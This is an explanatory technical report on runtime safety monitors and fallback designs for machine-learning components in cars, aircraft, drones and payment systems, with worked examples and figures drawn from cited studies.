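Most classifiers already produce numbers that look like confidence. A final step, the softmax, turns the network's raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, such as 0.90 for "stop", 0.07 for "give way" and 0.03 for "no entry". The simplest monitor rejects a prediction if the largest number is below a threshold. Another uses the entropy of the numbers, −Σ p log p, which is low when one class dominates and high when they are nearly equal. But a softmax value of 0.90 does not mean the answer is right 90% of the time. A monitor is needed most on OOD data, and *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) warns that softmax values may be overconfident there.

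Developers can also estimate uncertainty from how much several trained networks disagree, or from how much one network's outputs vary across repeated runs with random parts switched off. Hodge and colleagues consider these methods adequate for verification and for systems with low safety requirements, but not for most safety-critical use during operation.

An uncertainty wrapper estimates how often a model is wrong in situations like the current one, without changing the model. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) describes a wrapper in which a decision tree sorts situations by factors that people can understand, such as rain or the distance to a pedestrian. Engineers then run the model on labelled images that represent the intended use and weren't used to build the tree. They count the errors in each branch,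 and the wrapper reports an upper bound on the error rate at a chosen confidence level. If the model got 10 of 1,000 images in a branch wrong, the 95% upper bound is about 1.7%. With 1 error in 100 images, the bound is about 4.7%, even though the observed error rate is the same. The car can switch to its fallback whenever the bound exceeds a set limit.

The estimate can jump when a situation crosses from one branch into the next, for instance when a pedestrian is 15.1 metres away instead of 14.9. Gerber and colleagues tried five smoother alternatives, which all softened the jumps but were harder to interpret and took more computation. A wrapper also averages over everything its factors leave out. If no factor covers overhanging foliage, a sign hidden by it gets the same estimate as a visible one.

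Conformal prediction sets a monitor's alarm threshold with a statistical guarantee. The monitor computes a score that rises when something seems wrong. Engineers collect the scores of 999 new cases in which the system succeeded and use the 950th lowest as the threshold. As long as conditions stay the same, the next successful case has at most a 5% chance of scoring higher and causing a false alarm. The guarantee does not cover the share of failures the monitor will catch.

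In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) calibrate a monitor for robot arms on successful runs, trying conformal bands among other methods. The monitor raises an alarm if the current camera image looks like a failure or if the robot's next planned movement seems likely to lead to one. In one simulated test, its balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs that raised no alarm) was 77.0%, against 80.8% for a rival monitor. But its first alarm came, on average, 33% of the way through a failed run, against 81% for the rival, counting a missed failure as 100%. An earlier alarm is more useful to a fallback that takes time to work.

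### Consistency checks

A car's camera records the same sign in many frames, so the predictions for those frames should agree. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* describes a tool, PerceMon, in which engineers write such expectations as logical rules about objects in a video. These checks can expose an object that suddenly vanishes or a label that flips from "stop" to "give way" and back. Other checks test whether the position and shape of a detected object are plausible. Dario and colleagues note that these checks require expert knowledge and tend to suit only one application.

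They are useful against flickering detections but not against persistent misses, because a component that misses a sign in every frame is perfectly consistent.

### How to score a monitor

A monitor can accept a wrong prediction or reject a correct one. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, a paper by largely the same team that introduced the term OMS, proposed three measures that cover both mistakes. In their general form, the measures compare how safe the system is, and how much of its task it completes, with and without the monitor. Dario and colleagues simplify them to shares of all images:

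- Safety gain: the model is wrong and the monitor rejects its prediction.
- Residual hazard: the model is wrong and the monitor accepts its prediction.
- Availability cost: the model is right and the monitor rejects its prediction.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the model's error rate. Dividing the safety gain by the error rate gives the detection rate, the share of wrong predictions that the monitor flags.

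Scores for single images can greatly overstate how well the whole system performs. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car that brakes for pedestrians, with a monitor that stopped the car when the image had too little contrast or an object appeared implausibly suddenly. Scored image by image over 53 runs with various image faults, the monitor had a safety gain of 18.7%, a residual hazard of 6.0% and an availability cost of 6.5%, which gives a detection rate of about 76%. When they scored the same runs by accidents and driving time, the monitor prevented only half of the accidents, and availability fell by 80%. Each run ended at the first emergency stop, so a single false alarm could eliminate all the remaining driving time.

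False alarms can also be dangerous. If a monitor rejects a safe landing spot when a drone has to make an emergency landing, the drone may be left with only worse spots. For reasons like this, the survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) recommends testing a monitor within the system that will use it.

### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues tested their ODD, OOD and box monitors together on LARD, a public collection of landing images. They kept only the 7,868 of its 12,212 synthetic training images that met the limits on position and attitude. They used 6,410 images of 22 runways for training and 1,458 images of five other runways for validation. Using the same runways in both sets would have made the validation too easy. They fine-tuned YOLOv5-n, a small, fast object detector, on these images.

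The test set consisted of 2,212 synthetic images, each showing one of 79 new runways. Some images were outside the ODD. A detection counted as correct if the predicted and true boxes overlapped by at least 70% of the area they covered together. An image counted as wrong if the model missed the runway or made any false detection. The model erred on 20.2% of the images, or about 447.

The ODD and OOD monitors checked each image before the model ran, and the box monitor checked the result. As a benchmark, the last column of the table shows the safety gain from rejecting the same number of images at random, calculated from the other figures.

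| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Safety gain from random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 0% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 4.1% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 3.9% |
| OMS | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| ODD + OOD | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 7.0% |
| ODD + OMS | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 5.6% |
| OOD + OMS | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 5.5% |
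| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 8.2% |

Together, the three monitors detected 48% of the errors, cutting undetected errors from 20.2% to 10.5% of images. They also rejected correct predictions on 31.1% of images, and Dario and colleagues consider the resulting availability too low for a safety-critical system.

They also conclude that the monitors complement each other, because the combined gain is close to the sum of the separate gains. The benchmark results weaken this conclusion. The ODD and OOD monitors did little better than chance on these images, and monitors that reject images at random would also have nearly additive gains, since they would mostly reject different images. Only the OMS monitor clearly beat chance, with almost twice the safety gain of random rejection. About 17.7% of the predictions that passed all three monitors were still wrong, compared with 20.2% before monitoring.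 However, the OOD monitor was deliberately simple, and a more sophisticated one might perform better.

### The results on corrupted images

In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues altered the test images with excessive brightness, fog, noise and two kinds of blur, each at three strengths, which gave 15 altered versions of every image. The recorded position of the aircraft stayed the same, so the ODD monitor could not detect the changes. The table shows four of the 15 results.

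| Corruption | Model errors | OOD: safety gain | OOD: availability cost | OMS: safety gain | OMS: availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong noise | 81.6% | 81.6% | 18.4% | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Strong brightness | 60.5% | 60.5% | 39.5% | 20.4% | 9.8% |
| Strong fog | 29.3% | 28.1% | 66.6% | 8.0% | 9.0% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 6.0% | 13.4% | 6.2% | 10.8% |

The OOD monitor caught every error under strong noise and strong brightness because it rejected every image. Rejecting everything is reasonable under strong noise, where the model was wrong on four images out of five. In strong fog, the model still found the runway in about 71% of images, but the monitor rejected nearly all of them too. Dario and colleagues accept losing these correct predictions because they consider such conditions rare.

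The OMS monitor did much worse under noise and missed most of the errors. It depends on values from inside the network, which the noise has already disturbed. Dario and colleagues therefore recommend filtering out clearly unusual images first and then using the OMS monitor for the finer decisions.

Medium-strength frosted blur almost doubled the model's error rate, but the OOD monitor rejected only 19.4% of the blurred images, hardly more than the 19.1% it rejected without any corruption. Apparently the blur did not move the four image properties far enough from their usual values to trigger many more rejections.

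### The dispute over OOD detection

Researchers often test a monitor by mixing ordinary images with unusual ones and measuring how well it separates them. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin and colleagues argue that a good score on this test can give a false impression of safety.

They argue, in part, that "unusual" has no clear boundary. They brightened a set of test images step by step, and a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. It is unclear at which step the images become out-of-distribution (OOD). If they become OOD at the step where accuracy is 80.4%, a perfect OOD monitor will reject many images even though the network still classifies about four in five of them correctly.

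They also simulated a perfect OOD detector. They knew which images were unusual, so they could reject all of those and accept the rest. They did this for two types of network and 27 datasets, in which the unusual images showed new kinds of objects, had altered brightness or sharpness, or contained changes designed to fool the network. Even with new kinds of objects, the easiest case, the perfect detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because those errors were on ordinary images. In the other two cases, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct predictions.

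OOD scores were not reliable for choosing between monitors either. When Guérin and colleagues ranked six existing monitors by the model errors they caught, the order differed from a ranking by the unusual images they caught. They conclude that researchers should score every monitor on the model's errors and include unusual images in the test.

Under strong noise, the OMS monitor left errors undetected on 76.9% of images, while the OOD monitor left no errors undetected. The two positions are compatible. Joris Guérin is an author of both papers, and the later one scores monitors in the way the earlier one sets out. By that standard, checking the model worked better than checking the input on ordinary images, but worse under heavy corruption. The experiment tested only one OMS method, though, and another might work better under noise.

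### What a monitor is evidence for

A safety case can use a monitor as evidence only for failure modes where tests have shown that the monitor fires. For the runway system, the tests support a claim about runways missed because of strong noise but not because of frosted blur, although a safety case could list both under "poor image quality".

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) show in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* that a monitor can fail to support the claim it is meant to support. They wrote an assurance case about a detector that may miss a stopped car ahead, and built a monitor that learns in which weather, lighting and image conditions the detector is unreliable. They compared it with three other trained monitors and one that raised alarms at random. On missed objects in general, two of the trained monitors did no better than the random one. On the hazardous misses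 that the assurance case was about, the new monitor had a safety gain of zero.

Salvi and colleagues report results that give no reason to expect the monitor to trigger a fallback when the detector misses a stopped car. They explain that they had already excluded the worst conditions from the ODD, which left few hazards to catch. They also point to the monitor's low loss of availability, 3.2%, but a monitor that never fires would cause no loss.

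A claim about a monitor should therefore name the failure mode and state figures that a test can confirm or refute. Hodge and colleagues ask for a stated false-alarm rate at a stated detection rate, instead of "a robust OOD detector". For the stop-sign component, the requirement might be that the monitor flags at least 90% of signs missed in low sun and rejects at most 5% of correct predictions. (Choosing a threshold for conditions that nobody has tested is a harder problem, and the effect on total risk also depends on how well the fallback works.)

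The requirement also needs a time limit. Hodge and colleagues found that few papers report how long their monitors take to run, and even fewer give the worst-case time.

Evidence about a monitor's performance applies only to the model and conditions tested. Guerin and colleagues warn that the same monitoring method may perform differently with another model or in another application. Retraining the stop-sign component changes which signs it misses, so the team has to measure the monitor's detection rates again before using them in the safety case.

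## What can a system do instead of trusting the prediction?

When a monitor flags a prediction, the system needs something else to act on. The table lists six automatic fallbacks, roughly in order of how much of its task the system can still perform. (A person can sometimes take over instead, but an automatic fallback has to work even when nobody is ready to.)

| Fallback | Failure modes it answers | What it assumes | How it can cause harm |
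|---|---|---|---|
| Wider safety margin | A number that is too high or too low | The uncertainty estimate is sound | The margin turns out too small |
| Worst-case default | The same, and a missing number | Engineers know the worst possible value | A sudden jump to the default makes a vehicle brake |
| Simpler model | Missing or late input data, a crashed model | The system can tell which part failed | The simpler model makes more mistakes |
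| Independent verified channel | Missed obstacles, unsafe commands | The channel does not depend on whatever failed | The channel intervenes when there is no danger |
| Degraded mode | A lasting problem, such as fog or a dirty camera | The reduced task is safe in the current surroundings | A slow vehicle obstructs faster traffic |
| Minimal risk condition | Any failure the system can detect, even of an unknown kind | A stable state exists and the system can reach it | A vehicle stops in a dangerous place |

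### Margins and defaults

Suppose one lorry automatically follows another at a short distance, an arrangement known as platooning. If the leader brakes hard, the follower must be able to stop without hitting it. Groß, Adler and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception*, use this example to compare four ways of handling an uncertain prediction. In simplified form, the safe distance is:

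d_safe = follower's stopping distance − v² / (2gμ)

The subtracted term is the leader's braking distance. Here v is the leader's speed, g is 9.81 metres per second squared, and μ is the friction coefficient, which describes how well the leader's tyres grip the road. A data-driven component estimates μ.

Underestimating the friction is dangerous, while overestimating it only makes the gap longer than necessary. At 70 kilometres an hour, a leader on a road with a friction coefficient of 0.8 can stop in about 24 metres. If the component reports 0.6, the follower's software calculates that the leader needs 32 metres, and the gap is 8 metres too short.

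Without the component, the follower would always have to assume the highest possible friction, which is 1.1 in the simulation. The four patterns use the estimate when it is good enough:

- Uncertainty supervisor: the component supplies one value and the probability that this value is too low. If the probability exceeds a fixed limit, the supervisor replaces the value with the worst-case default of 1.1.
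- Safety margin selector: the component supplies this probability for every possible value. The selector picks a value that is high enough to meet the limit.
- Adaptive uncertainty supervisor: this works like the supervisor, but the limit depends on the situation. It could be looser at low speed, for instance, where a collision would do less damage.
- Adaptive safety margin selector: this combines the full range of probabilities with a limit that depends on the situation.

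Suppose the component's best estimate of friction is 0.80, its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.04, and the chance that the true friction exceeds the value used must be no more than one in a million. The true friction is as likely to be above 0.80 as below it, so the designers have the component add a fixed margin, say 0.15, and report 0.95. The chance that the true friction exceeds 0.95 is about 1 in 11,000, which is above the limit, so the supervisor discards the estimate and uses the default of 1.1. The adaptive selector instead uses 0.99, the lowest value that meets the limit. At 70 kilometres an hour, this allows a gap about 2 metres shorter than the default does. If a driver is watching and the limit rises to one in 100,000, the selector can use 0.97.

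An adaptive limit can be abused. Groß and colleagues quote a warning in the car-safety standard ISO 26262 against dividing driving into situations so fine-grained that the required level of protection becomes inappropriately low.

In the simulation, both vehicles drove at the same speed, between 60 and 80 kilometres an hour, in weather from dry to icy. A driver supervised the system half the time, and the two limits matched those in the example above. The table shows the average distance the following vehicle had to keep, for a fast automatic controller and for a reaction time closer to a human's.

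| Method | Reaction time 0.1 s | Reaction time 0.8 s |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case default only | 14.67 m | 33.35 m |
| One uncertainty figure for all situations | 13.73 m | 32.41 m |
| Uncertainty supervisor | 12.65 m | 31.33 m |
| Adaptive uncertainty supervisor | 12.31 m | 30.99 m |
| Safety margin selector | 10.64 m | 29.32 m |
| Adaptive safety margin selector | 10.36 m | 29.04 m |

The best pattern shortened the distance by about 29% in the first case and 13% in the second. The reduction is 4.3 metres in both cases, because the slower reaction adds 18.7 metres to every row. The plain supervisor shortens the distance by 2 metres compared with the worst-case default, and using the full range of probabilities shortens it by another 2. Adapting the limit shortens it by only about 0.3 metres more.

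The patterns don't help if the component is too imprecise. With a friction of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1, none of them improved on the worst-case default.

These results concern performance and do not show that the patterns are safe. The simulation calculates the uncertainty from the same curve that generates the errors, so the uncertainty is correct by construction. A real component would need evidence that its uncertainty estimates are correct. An uncertainty wrapper, which counts a model's errors on test data, would need about three million error-free test cases for each type of situation it distinguishes to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most one in a million. Groß and colleagues also leave open how to treat errors that persist from one moment to the next.

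A worst-case default needs less evidence, but engineers have to know which direction is dangerous. The worst case is excellent grip for the leader and poor grip for the follower. An engineer who assumed ice for both vehicles would overestimate the leader's stopping distance. Switching to the default can also force the follower to slow down in front of the vehicle behind it. If the leader's assumed friction jumps from 0.9 to 1.1 at 70 kilometres an hour, the required gap immediately grows by almost 4 metres.

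### A simpler model

If the input data are the problem, a model that does not use them can take over. *Hierarchical Fallback Architecture for High Risk Online Machine Learning Inference* (Polleti, Del Sant and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system at Trustly, which checks bank payments for fraud in near real time. The main model uses several groups of input values (features), many of which come from the customers' banks. A bank's server may be down or send corrupted data, and the model itself may be slow or unavailable.

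The system has three layers of fallback:

1. If a group of features is missing, a model that the team trained without that group assesses the payment.
2. If the main model does not answer in time, the system may try again. With 300 milliseconds for the whole assessment and 100 milliseconds per attempt, there is time for three attempts at most.
3. If no other model is available, a small model inside the main application does the job with fewer features.

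Training separate models lets the team measure their accuracy in advance. It is much harder to predict how the main model would perform with part of its data missing.

The number of models can grow quickly. With three feature groups, A, B and C, there are six ways to lose some but not all of them, and with N groups there are 2^N − 2. (The paper gives N!, which is also 6 for three groups but is too high for four or more.) Polleti and colleagues suggest dropping models that add little. For example, if a model that uses only C performs as well as one that uses B and C, the team can keep just the C model.

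The paper reports accuracy as the area under the precision–recall curve, which reflects how well a model finds rare cases without raising too many false alarms. The weakest of the models with a missing feature group scored about 9% lower than the main model. The small built-in model scored about 58% lower, but fewer than one payment in ten million reaches it. The paper does not report how much fraud the architecture prevented.

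None of these layers helps if all the data arrive on time but the main model is wrong, for example about a new type of fraud. Nor do they help with corrupted data until someone notices the corruption. Because the backups are less accurate, criminals who learn of an outage have a better chance of getting a fraudulent payment through.

Sometimes the same model can give a less specific answer. *Graceful Degradation and Related Fields* (Dymond, 2021), a survey of how vision models can cope better with unfamiliar data, gives the example of a drone over a disaster area. The drone may recognise that land is flooded but not what type of land is under the water. A rescue team can still use this answer, though it is not enough for software that needs the exact type of land.

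### The Simplex architecture

A simpler model may still be a learned model that nobody can verify. The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered, instead pairs an unverified controller with a verified one. It has three parts:

- a high-performance controller, which can be a neural network
- a backup controller that is simple enough for engineers to verify
- a decision module that switches between the two.

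Engineers have to verify the backup and the decision module, but not the high-performance controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that engineers can change that controller without repeating the verification. This is a major advantage over a monitor that they have to test again after every retraining.

The decision module must switch to the backup while it can still keep the system safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it meets all safety constraints, and recoverable if the backup, starting from there, can keep the system within the recoverable states from then on. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. Its state is admissible because the car has not hit anything yet, but it is not recoverable.

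Now suppose a car approaches a wall at 20 metres per second and the backup can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop, so at this speed a state is recoverable if at least 40 metres remain. If the decision module runs every tenth of a second, switching at 40 metres may be too late. Before the next check, the high-performance controller could accelerate at, say, 2 metres per second squared. The car would cover another 2.0 metres and reach 20.2 metres per second, from which it needs 40.8 metres to stop. The module therefore has to switch if less than 42.8 metres remain. In general:

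distance left − distance covered before the next check ≥ braking distance from the speed at the next check

If this holds for the most dangerous command the high-performance controller could give, it can stay in charge until the next check.

The guarantee holds only if the car starts in a recoverable state and the calculation matches the real car. If the road is wet and the brakes achieve only 3 metres per second squared, the car needs about 67 metres to stop instead of 40. According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), the backup and the decision module must also run in every control cycle, so a computer crash that stops both leaves the car unprotected.

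The system also needs a rule for when to switch back. Two controllers that each keep a system stable can make it unstable if control switches rapidly between them. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) therefore sets a minimum dwell time, during which the backup has to stabilise the system before the high-performance controller can resume.

Engineers can rarely calculate the recoverable region exactly, and the system switches to the backup too late if they overestimate it or needlessly if they underestimate it. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to reduce needless switching. It does the heavy calculations in advance for many small ranges of conditions, then combines the results that fit the current situation while the system is running.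 It also provides several backup controllers, since one may be able to recover from a state that another cannot. On a path-following robot, the decision module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than 10% of the control cycle.

Simplex protects against bad commands only if the decision module has correct information about the surroundings. If the module gets its distance to the wall from a camera component that has missed the wall, it will not switch to the verified backup, which would have braked. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, consider this a general difficulty. A guard for a self-driving car has to perceive other road users, which is hard to do without machine learning.

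### Synergistic Simplex

Such a guard exists for one task, detecting that an obstacle is there. In a design called Perception Simplex, a conventional program searches data from a lidar (a laser scanner) for obstacles. It is certain to detect any obstacle at distance x whose height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the program. A low obstacle must be closer before detection is certain, which limits the car's safe speed. If the machine-learning software misses an obstacle that the conventional program detects, the car brakes to a full stop.

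The lidar program cannot tell which lane an obstacle is in, so the car may also stop for something beside its path. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, address this by letting the verified and the unverified software exchange information in both directions. (Sha is one of the authors.)

One link carries lane positions from the machine-learning software to the safety software. The car still brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, but it only releases the throttle for one in the next lane and ignores anything farther away. When the machine-learning software proposes an unsafe action, the safety software uses the other link to send back the constraint, such as the obstacle's location, and request a new plan. The car follows the new plan if it passes the check and otherwise brakes as before.

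Safety standards normally forbid safety software from relying on unverified machine learning. Bansal and colleagues argue that an exception is justified if the information comes from a function independent of the one being protected. For example, lane detection qualifies when the protected function is obstacle detection, because neither uses the other's output. A program that prepares images for obstacle detection would not qualify, since one fault in it could disable both obstacle detection and the safety software protecting it.

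The lane link was tested in a driving simulator, with ten runs for each combination of design and scenario. In every run, the machine-learning software failed to respond to a stationary obstacle.

| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle near the lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
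| Synergistic Simplex, lane link only | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

When the obstacle was near the lane, completed runs took about 15 seconds with either safety design and 10.5 seconds without one. A separate test of the replanning link used a different simulator. In that test, the car got past an obstacle in its own lane and completed the route in 29 of 39 runs. Nobody has yet tested the two links together in one car.

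The proof assumes that obstacles do not move towards the car, that no sensor fails and that lane detection is correct. The last assumption is the most debatable. If the lane detector wrongly places an obstacle in the next lane, Synergistic Simplex may only release the throttle, whereas Perception Simplex would brake. Bansal and colleagues argue that a car with faulty lane detection is dangerous anyway, because it may drift into oncoming traffic, and that Perception Simplex offers no guarantee in this case either.

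Their own formulas do show that some protection is lost when both functions fail. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane fault leads to an unsafe plan, f₂ the same for an obstacle fault, and f₃ the probability that a lane fault disables the safety software. When both faults are present, the probability of an unsafe plan is:

- f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ with machine learning alone
- f₁ with Perception Simplex
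- f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with Synergistic Simplex.

If f₁ is 0.2 and the other two are 0.5, the results are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.4. How much this matters depends on how often both functions fail together. Independence in the proof's sense does not make such failures rare, because both functions process the same sensor data and glare could affect both. A team that adopts the design should therefore include this double fault in its safety case.

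### Lookup tables behind a neural network

In some applications, engineers can find all of a network's errors before it goes into service. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its approved behaviour consists of lookup tables that give the best advisory, such as "strong left", for each combination of distance, direction and other values. The tables need at least 4 gigabytes of memory, but a current flight computer may have only 512 megabytes. Neural networks can compress the tables, but they may sometimes give the wrong advisory.

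Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, combine the two:

1. They divide the space of possible inputs into boxes, using the grid values of the tables as edges.
2. For each box, a verification tool tries to prove that the network can only give advisories that the tables also allow there.
3. Where the proof fails, they keep the table entries for that box.
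4. In flight, a check module determines whether the current input lies in one of the stored boxes. If it does, the system uses the table entries, and otherwise the network.

The check module does not need to estimate uncertainty, because the team has already established where the network can be trusted. If the tool fails to verify a box where the network is correct, the system uses the table there and still gives the right advisory. The only drawback is the extra memory this takes. The original study covered 304,000 boxes, with both aircraft at fixed speeds.

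Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, applied the idea to two simplified, open-source relatives of the system, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents. They ran the networks on every grid point and stored each point where the answer was wrong, instead of proving anything about whole boxes.

| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
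| Grid points the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the stored table entries | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

For climbs and descents, 2.23% of the answers are wrong, or roughly 800,000 of 36.5 million grid points. The fallback therefore takes up more than 99% of the memory, though a more compact format could shrink the whole system to an estimated 20 MiB.

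The combined system agrees with the tables at every grid point, but aircraft are usually between grid points. The software then uses the nearest point, whereas the original tables interpolate between several. Christensen and colleagues leave a guarantee between grid points to future work. Their tables are also much smaller, with 53,792 points in each part of the system, compared with about 1.2 billion in a comparable grid for the full ACAS Xu.

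The method handles only one failure mode, an advisory that differs from the table. It does not help if a sensor reports the wrong distance or if the table itself is wrong. It also needs a table with the correct answer for every possible input. No such table exists for camera images, so a traffic-sign detector cannot use this method.

### Degraded modes

When a problem lasts, as with fog or a dirty lens, a system can continue with a reduced task. For a vehicle, this often means driving more slowly. With gentle braking at 3 metres per second squared, a car needs about 32 metres to stop from 50 kilometres an hour but only 12 metres from 30. If fog limits its camera to detecting obstacles within 20 metres, the car can stop in time only at the lower speed. This assumes that the system has a reliable estimate of the camera's detection range.

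Engineers also have to work out the order of steps for changing from one mode to another, according to *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024). If a car turned off its usual steering software before the replacement was running, nothing would control the steering for a moment. The paper also recommends several layers of supervision, the last of which is simple and conventional. The safety argument depends on this last layer, but the others should be good enough that the system never needs it.

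A system can be safe at every moment and still be heading for trouble. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, simulated a car whose planner gave faulty commands, such as skipping a required checkpoint, entering a restricted area or using up too much of a limited fuel budget. They ran 108 drives with each method:

| Method | Missions completed | Mission faults detected | Fallbacks per drive |
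|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 44% | 0% | 0 |
| Simplex | 44% | 0% | 1.4 |
| Monitor of the current mission state | 44% | 41% | 30.3 |
| Monitor that predicts the mission's progress | 73% | 59% | 5.4 |

Simplex made no difference because it checked only for immediate dangers such as collisions. The monitor of the current state detected 41% of the faults and triggered the fallback about 30 times per drive, yet the car completed no more missions than without protection. Tsai and Hariri explain that the monitor often intervened when the mission was already in serious difficulty. The fallback, which kept the car in its lane at a lower speed, could not make up for a missed checkpoint.

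### Why stopping is not always safe

If a system cannot continue its task, the last resort is a minimal risk condition, a stable state in which the remaining risk is as low as the circumstances allow. For example, Bloomfield and Rushby call it a "safe failure" when a failed train comes to a halt, after which the operator can take it out of service. The signalling system keeps other trains away from the stationary train, but many other systems have no such protection.

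An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, but a fallback can return it to level flight. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a tight turn over Arizona, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. As Hobbs and colleagues recount, an automatic system detected the coming crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The unreliable controller here was a person, but the same fallback could protect against an unreliable neural network. It works only if enough height remains for the manoeuvre, and level flight is safe only temporarily, because the aircraft still has to land before its fuel runs out.

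Stopping a medical device can deprive a patient of treatment. A ventilator that shuts down because its software flags a sensor as unreliable stops helping the patient breathe. With an insulin pump, the right response depends on the failure mode and on how long the response lasts. If the pump's software may be overestimating the patient's blood sugar, pausing the insulin prevents an overdose. But if the pause lasts for many hours, blood sugar can rise dangerously, so a better fallback may be a preset background dose and an alarm.

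A car can stop, but if it stops in a lane with moving traffic, it becomes an obstacle. A driver approaching at 100 kilometres an hour covers 28 metres every second and may not expect a stationary car. In the tests of Perception Simplex, the car came to a full stop in nine out of ten runs because of an obstacle that was not in its way. The simulated road had no other traffic, so stopping could not cause a collision. On public roads, however, vehicles have caused harm while carrying out a fallback.

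Pulling over to the hard shoulder is usually safer than stopping in the lane, but more of the car has to be working. To stop in its lane, the car needs brakes and some way to keep its course for a few seconds. To reach the shoulder, it also has to detect the lane markings, check for traffic beside and behind it, and check that the shoulder is clear. If the failure has disabled the cameras, the car may be unable to do any of these extra tasks. Engineers therefore have to plan more than one minimal risk condition and specify which parts of the car must still be working for each.

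## When can a person serve as the fallback?

A person can act as the fallback in three roles. A supervisor watches the system and has to notice the failure without an alarm. A person on call does other things until the system alerts them. A decision-maker receives the prediction as advice and may reject it. An assurance case that relies on a person has to show that this person has the necessary information, time, authority and skill, and is available when needed.

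| | Supervisor | Person on request | Decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Driver watching a car that steers itself | Driver who reads until the car calls, or a remote operator | Doctor who sees a recommended dose |
| Information | The failure is visible from the driver's seat | The request makes clear what is wrong | The doctor has facts about the patient that do not come from the model |
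| Time | Enough is left after the driver notices | Enough is left after the request, even for slow responders | The doctor can check the advice before it takes effect |
| Authority and skill | The pedals and wheel always override the system, and the driver can handle the car | The same, or the car accepts the operator's instructions | The doctor may refuse, and could choose a dose unaided |
| Availability | The driver keeps watching for the whole trip | The driver is awake, or enough operators are on duty | The doctor is not swamped with advice, and a senior colleague is within reach |

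Formal authority to overrule an AI system may not be enough for a person to serve as its fallback. Habli and colleagues point out that staff are less able to oversee an AI system in an organisation where they do not feel safe disagreeing with it. If a hospital gives doctors the right to refuse a recommendation but asks them to justify every refusal to a manager, they may rarely refuse.

### Drivers who supervise

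In a car with partial automation, the system steers and controls the speed while the driver watches the road and remains responsible. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 recordings of real drivers taking back control from such systems. They reviewed the recordings by hand and kept 6,206 in which the car was following its lane or another car, leaving out planned actions such as turning or stopping at a red light.

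In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system switched off. This doesn't mean that the driver noticed a failure each time, because some systems switch off only after the driver has touched the brake or the wheel.

The danger often grew briefly after the driver took over. Wang and Zhou measured it by the time to collision, which is the gap to the car ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 78.5% of the 2,031 cases where the car was still closing in on another when the system switched off, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the switch. A safety case therefore can't assume that the hazard ends when the driver takes control.

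Every recording in the collection contains a takeover, so the data cannot be used to estimate how often drivers fail to intervene when they should, as happened in the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona. A safety case that relies on a human supervisor needs that failure rate.

### Drivers who take over on request

With more automation, the driver may read or watch a film until the car signals them to take over. Researchers measure takeover time from this signal, or from a critical event on the road, to the driver's first deliberate braking or steering. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times, one for each group and condition, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and had a mean of 2.72 seconds.

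Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same study:

- Holding a device such as a phone or tablet added 1.33 seconds on average.
- A visual task that left the hands free added only 0.29 seconds.
- Having the eyes closed added 1.19 seconds, though few studies tested this.
- A request with sound or vibration saved about 1.4 seconds over a purely visual one, again in few studies.
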